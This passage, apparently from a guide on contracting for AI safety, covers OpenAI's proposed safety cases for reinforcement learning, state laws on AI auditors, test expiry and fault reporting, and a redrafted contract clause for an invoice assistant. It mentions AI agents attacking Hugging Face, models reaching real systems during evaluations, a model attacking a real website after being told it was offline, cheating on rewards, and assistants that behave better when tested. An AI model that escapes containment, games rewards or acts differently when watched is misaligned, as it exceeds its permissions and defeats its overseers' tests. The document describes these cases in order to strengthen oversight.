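In September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually be good enough to count as a safety case, which *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls an "aspirational north star".

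The guidelines cover three areas, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further work.
- For containment, they should attack their own test environments with partly trained models to find ways out, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can edit.
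- For monitoring, they should watch agents live and pause a run automatically when necessary.

A safety case can therefore contain pass marks of its own. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its release to customers.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for training should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a personal reason to take it seriously, but all of these managers work for a company that wants the run to go ahead.

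By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

In News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI also proposes a similar rule for other developers, under which they would demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed limits on capability. A test would then determine when a developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate, not whether the model is safe.

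The proposed measure is perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step when predicting a text, so lower is better. It has serious weaknesses as a legal threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures, which come from its internal code.

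#### What can go wrong with a safety case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look only for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors in his official review in 2009. The people who wrote the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40 percent of the hazards they identified unresolved.

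AI adds a further difficulty because nobody can yet calculate what a new model will do in an unfamiliar situation, the way an engineer can calculate how a wing will respond to a load. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Feakins and colleagues call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

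A safety case is also expensive to write and judge, and two competent reviewers may disagree about it. A buyer can reduce the risk of a one-sided argument by paying an outside expert to look for flaws in it. There is still little evidence that safety cases make AI systems safer. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases and have good safety records, but strict regulators, decades of accident data and many other precautions may also explain those records.

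### Bring in an independent verifier

An outside tester has less reason than the supplier to report only the best run or to write a flattering argument. Three state laws signed in 2026 are meant to build a profession of AI auditors, but none sets a passing score.

| | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main provision | The state designates expert auditors | Auditors must register | The largest developers need an annual audit |
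| Important date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audits required from 1 January 2028 |
| Does a developer have to hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes, if it trains frontier models and has revenue above $500 million |

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations". Despite the name, the signed text (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) says designation means only that an auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI and in identifying suitable metrics and methods. The state doesn't vouch for any model the auditor examines, and the law expressly rules out an endorsement. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so the state can judge an auditor's tests without writing any into the statute. An auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the amount can't depend on the result.

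The law gives developers little protection in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. The fact that somebody performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The text doesn't mention the audit's outcome, so a developer might try to take credit for an audit that went badly, though a court would probably want to see the findings. But failing to meet one of these standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

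Earlier drafts would have given a passing result far more weight. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, and the law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Under that version, an injured person could have lost a claim because the model met a private certifier's standard, and developers would have had a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. A later draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission with minimum and advanced safety standards. The signed law has neither the immunity nor the commission.

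AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), once the registry opens, anyone offering or conducting a "covered" AI audit must be registered. As in SB 813, such an audit examines the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. An earlier version had a stronger safeguard, which would have banned auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit.

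The registry doesn't create any audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes it as preparation for audits that later laws might require. The state expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Citizen Portal reported from a hearing that the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. That is fair, though SB 813 now requires the state to work on such standards.

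Illinois goes further, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Developers must also publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks, so a company that dropped a pass mark, as xAI did, would have to explain why.

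The duties include following the developer's own framework, with thresholds the developer chose, so an auditor could confirm full compliance by a company whose thresholds were far too lenient. The audit provisions in the engrossed text do not give a developer immunity for a clean report. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

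An audit of procedures can miss faults in the product itself, as has happened outside AI. The French company PIP held a quality-system certificate from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland while it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. A buyer should therefore have the right to unannounced tests of the product, as well as reviews of the supplier's paperwork.

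### Plan for the test to change or fail

A contract that records exactly what was tested, and with which version of the test, can require a retest whenever either changes. But if the supplier updates the assistant every two weeks and a full test costs $5,000, testing every update costs $130,000 a year. A shorter test for small updates would save money, but the parties would then have to define which updates count as small.

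The test should also expire. Under the EU's Code, companies have to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if a serious incident suggests that a framework is inadequate. Each update needs a version number and an explanation of the change. A private contract can treat a test the same way, but it also has to specify who chooses the replacement, because a court may decline to choose one, as in the jet fuel dispute.

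Sometimes a fault is found only after the system has passed. SC Media published a commentary on this problem after several cyber evaluations went wrong in 2026. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. In a separate test by the company Irregular, OpenAI's model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario.

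One customer's incident can therefore cast doubt on another customer's results. The commentary recommends three contract terms:

1. The tester keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the test software, the network settings, and the model and safeguards it tested.
2. The tester notifies every customer whose runs passed through a faulty set-up, even if it discovered the fault while working for somebody else.
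3. A customer can ask the tester to check whether a fault affected its past runs.

These terms would help a buyer decide whether to trust an old score, if the tester kept the records from the start, but they wouldn't have prevented the attack on the website. They could also cover faulty grading, which OpenAI found in two coding benchmarks long after companies had begun to advertise their scores on them.

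### The sample clause redrafted

The original clause defined a safe assistant in two sentences. A version that uses all of these remedies might read:

> 1. The supplier shall deliver an assistant that is safe for sorting and paying the buyer's invoices.
> 2. The assistant is safe if, and only if, it (a) passes Test T, (b) pays nobody outside the buyer's list of approved suppliers, and (c) creates no unreasonable risk of injury or loss when the buyer uses it as agreed. A pass on Test T is evidence of (c) but does not prove it.
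> 3. The assistant passes Test T if at least 92 percent of its answers to 1,000 new questions contain none of the listed harms, no answer contains a harm marked "severe", and it answers at least 95 percent of 300 harmless requests.
> 4. A tester chosen by both parties shall write the questions according to the published specification, keep them secret, and test the version the buyer will use.
> 5. Each month the tester shall check 500 randomly chosen tasks from real use and report the results to both parties.
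> 6. The tester shall repeat Test T every six months and before any change to the assistant's model, instructions, safeguards, tools or use. Before the assistant gains a new tool or use, the supplier shall also provide a safety case.
> 7. Test T expires after 12 months. If the parties cannot agree on a successor, the tester shall choose one that follows NIST's current guidance.
> 8. Anyone who learns of a material fault in the test shall tell the others within five working days, and the tester shall rescore every affected result.

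An assistant with a true rate of 90 percent would reach the 92 percent threshold only about 2 percent of the time. The drawback of this margin is that an assistant with a true rate of 93 percent would miss it about 10 percent of the time.

| Added words | What they do | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "for sorting and paying the buyer's invoices" | Tie safety to a particular use | Whether answering a supplier's complaint is part of that use |
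| "if, and only if" | Make the score necessary but not enough, and rule out further conditions | Little, if they agree on what (b) and (c) mean |
| "pays nobody outside the buyer's list" | Cover the $40,000 payment without any debate about the word "safe" | Who is responsible if a fraudster gets onto the list |
| "no unreasonable risk" | Covers dangers that nobody listed | How much risk is reasonable |
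| "no answer contains a harm marked 'severe'" | Prevents polite answers from making up for dangerous ones | Whether a particular answer is severe |
| "new questions" and "keep them secret" | Stop the supplier from training on the test | Whether the questions match the specification |
| "randomly chosen tasks from real use" | Help to catch an assistant that behaves better in tests | Whether a bad month shows a fault or bad luck |
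| "before any change" | Prevents an old score from covering a new system | Whether a change to the buyer's own software counts |
| "expires after 12 months" | Prevents an outdated test from deciding the matter | Whether the successor is unfairly hard |
| "rescore every affected result" | Corrects passes and failures that came from a faulty test | Who pays for decisions already taken |

A judge may have to decide what "no unreasonable risk" means, but without that phrase the supplier would again be responsible only for the dangers on its lists. The parties can narrow the dispute by agreeing on examples, such as a maximum loss per payment, but they can't list every danger in advance.

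A buyer doesn't need all these terms for an assistant that only sorts invoices for twelve accountants and can't send money. It might keep only the limit on use, the short test after each change and the duty to report faults. If the buyer later wants the assistant to make payments, it should negotiate the other terms before connecting the bank account.
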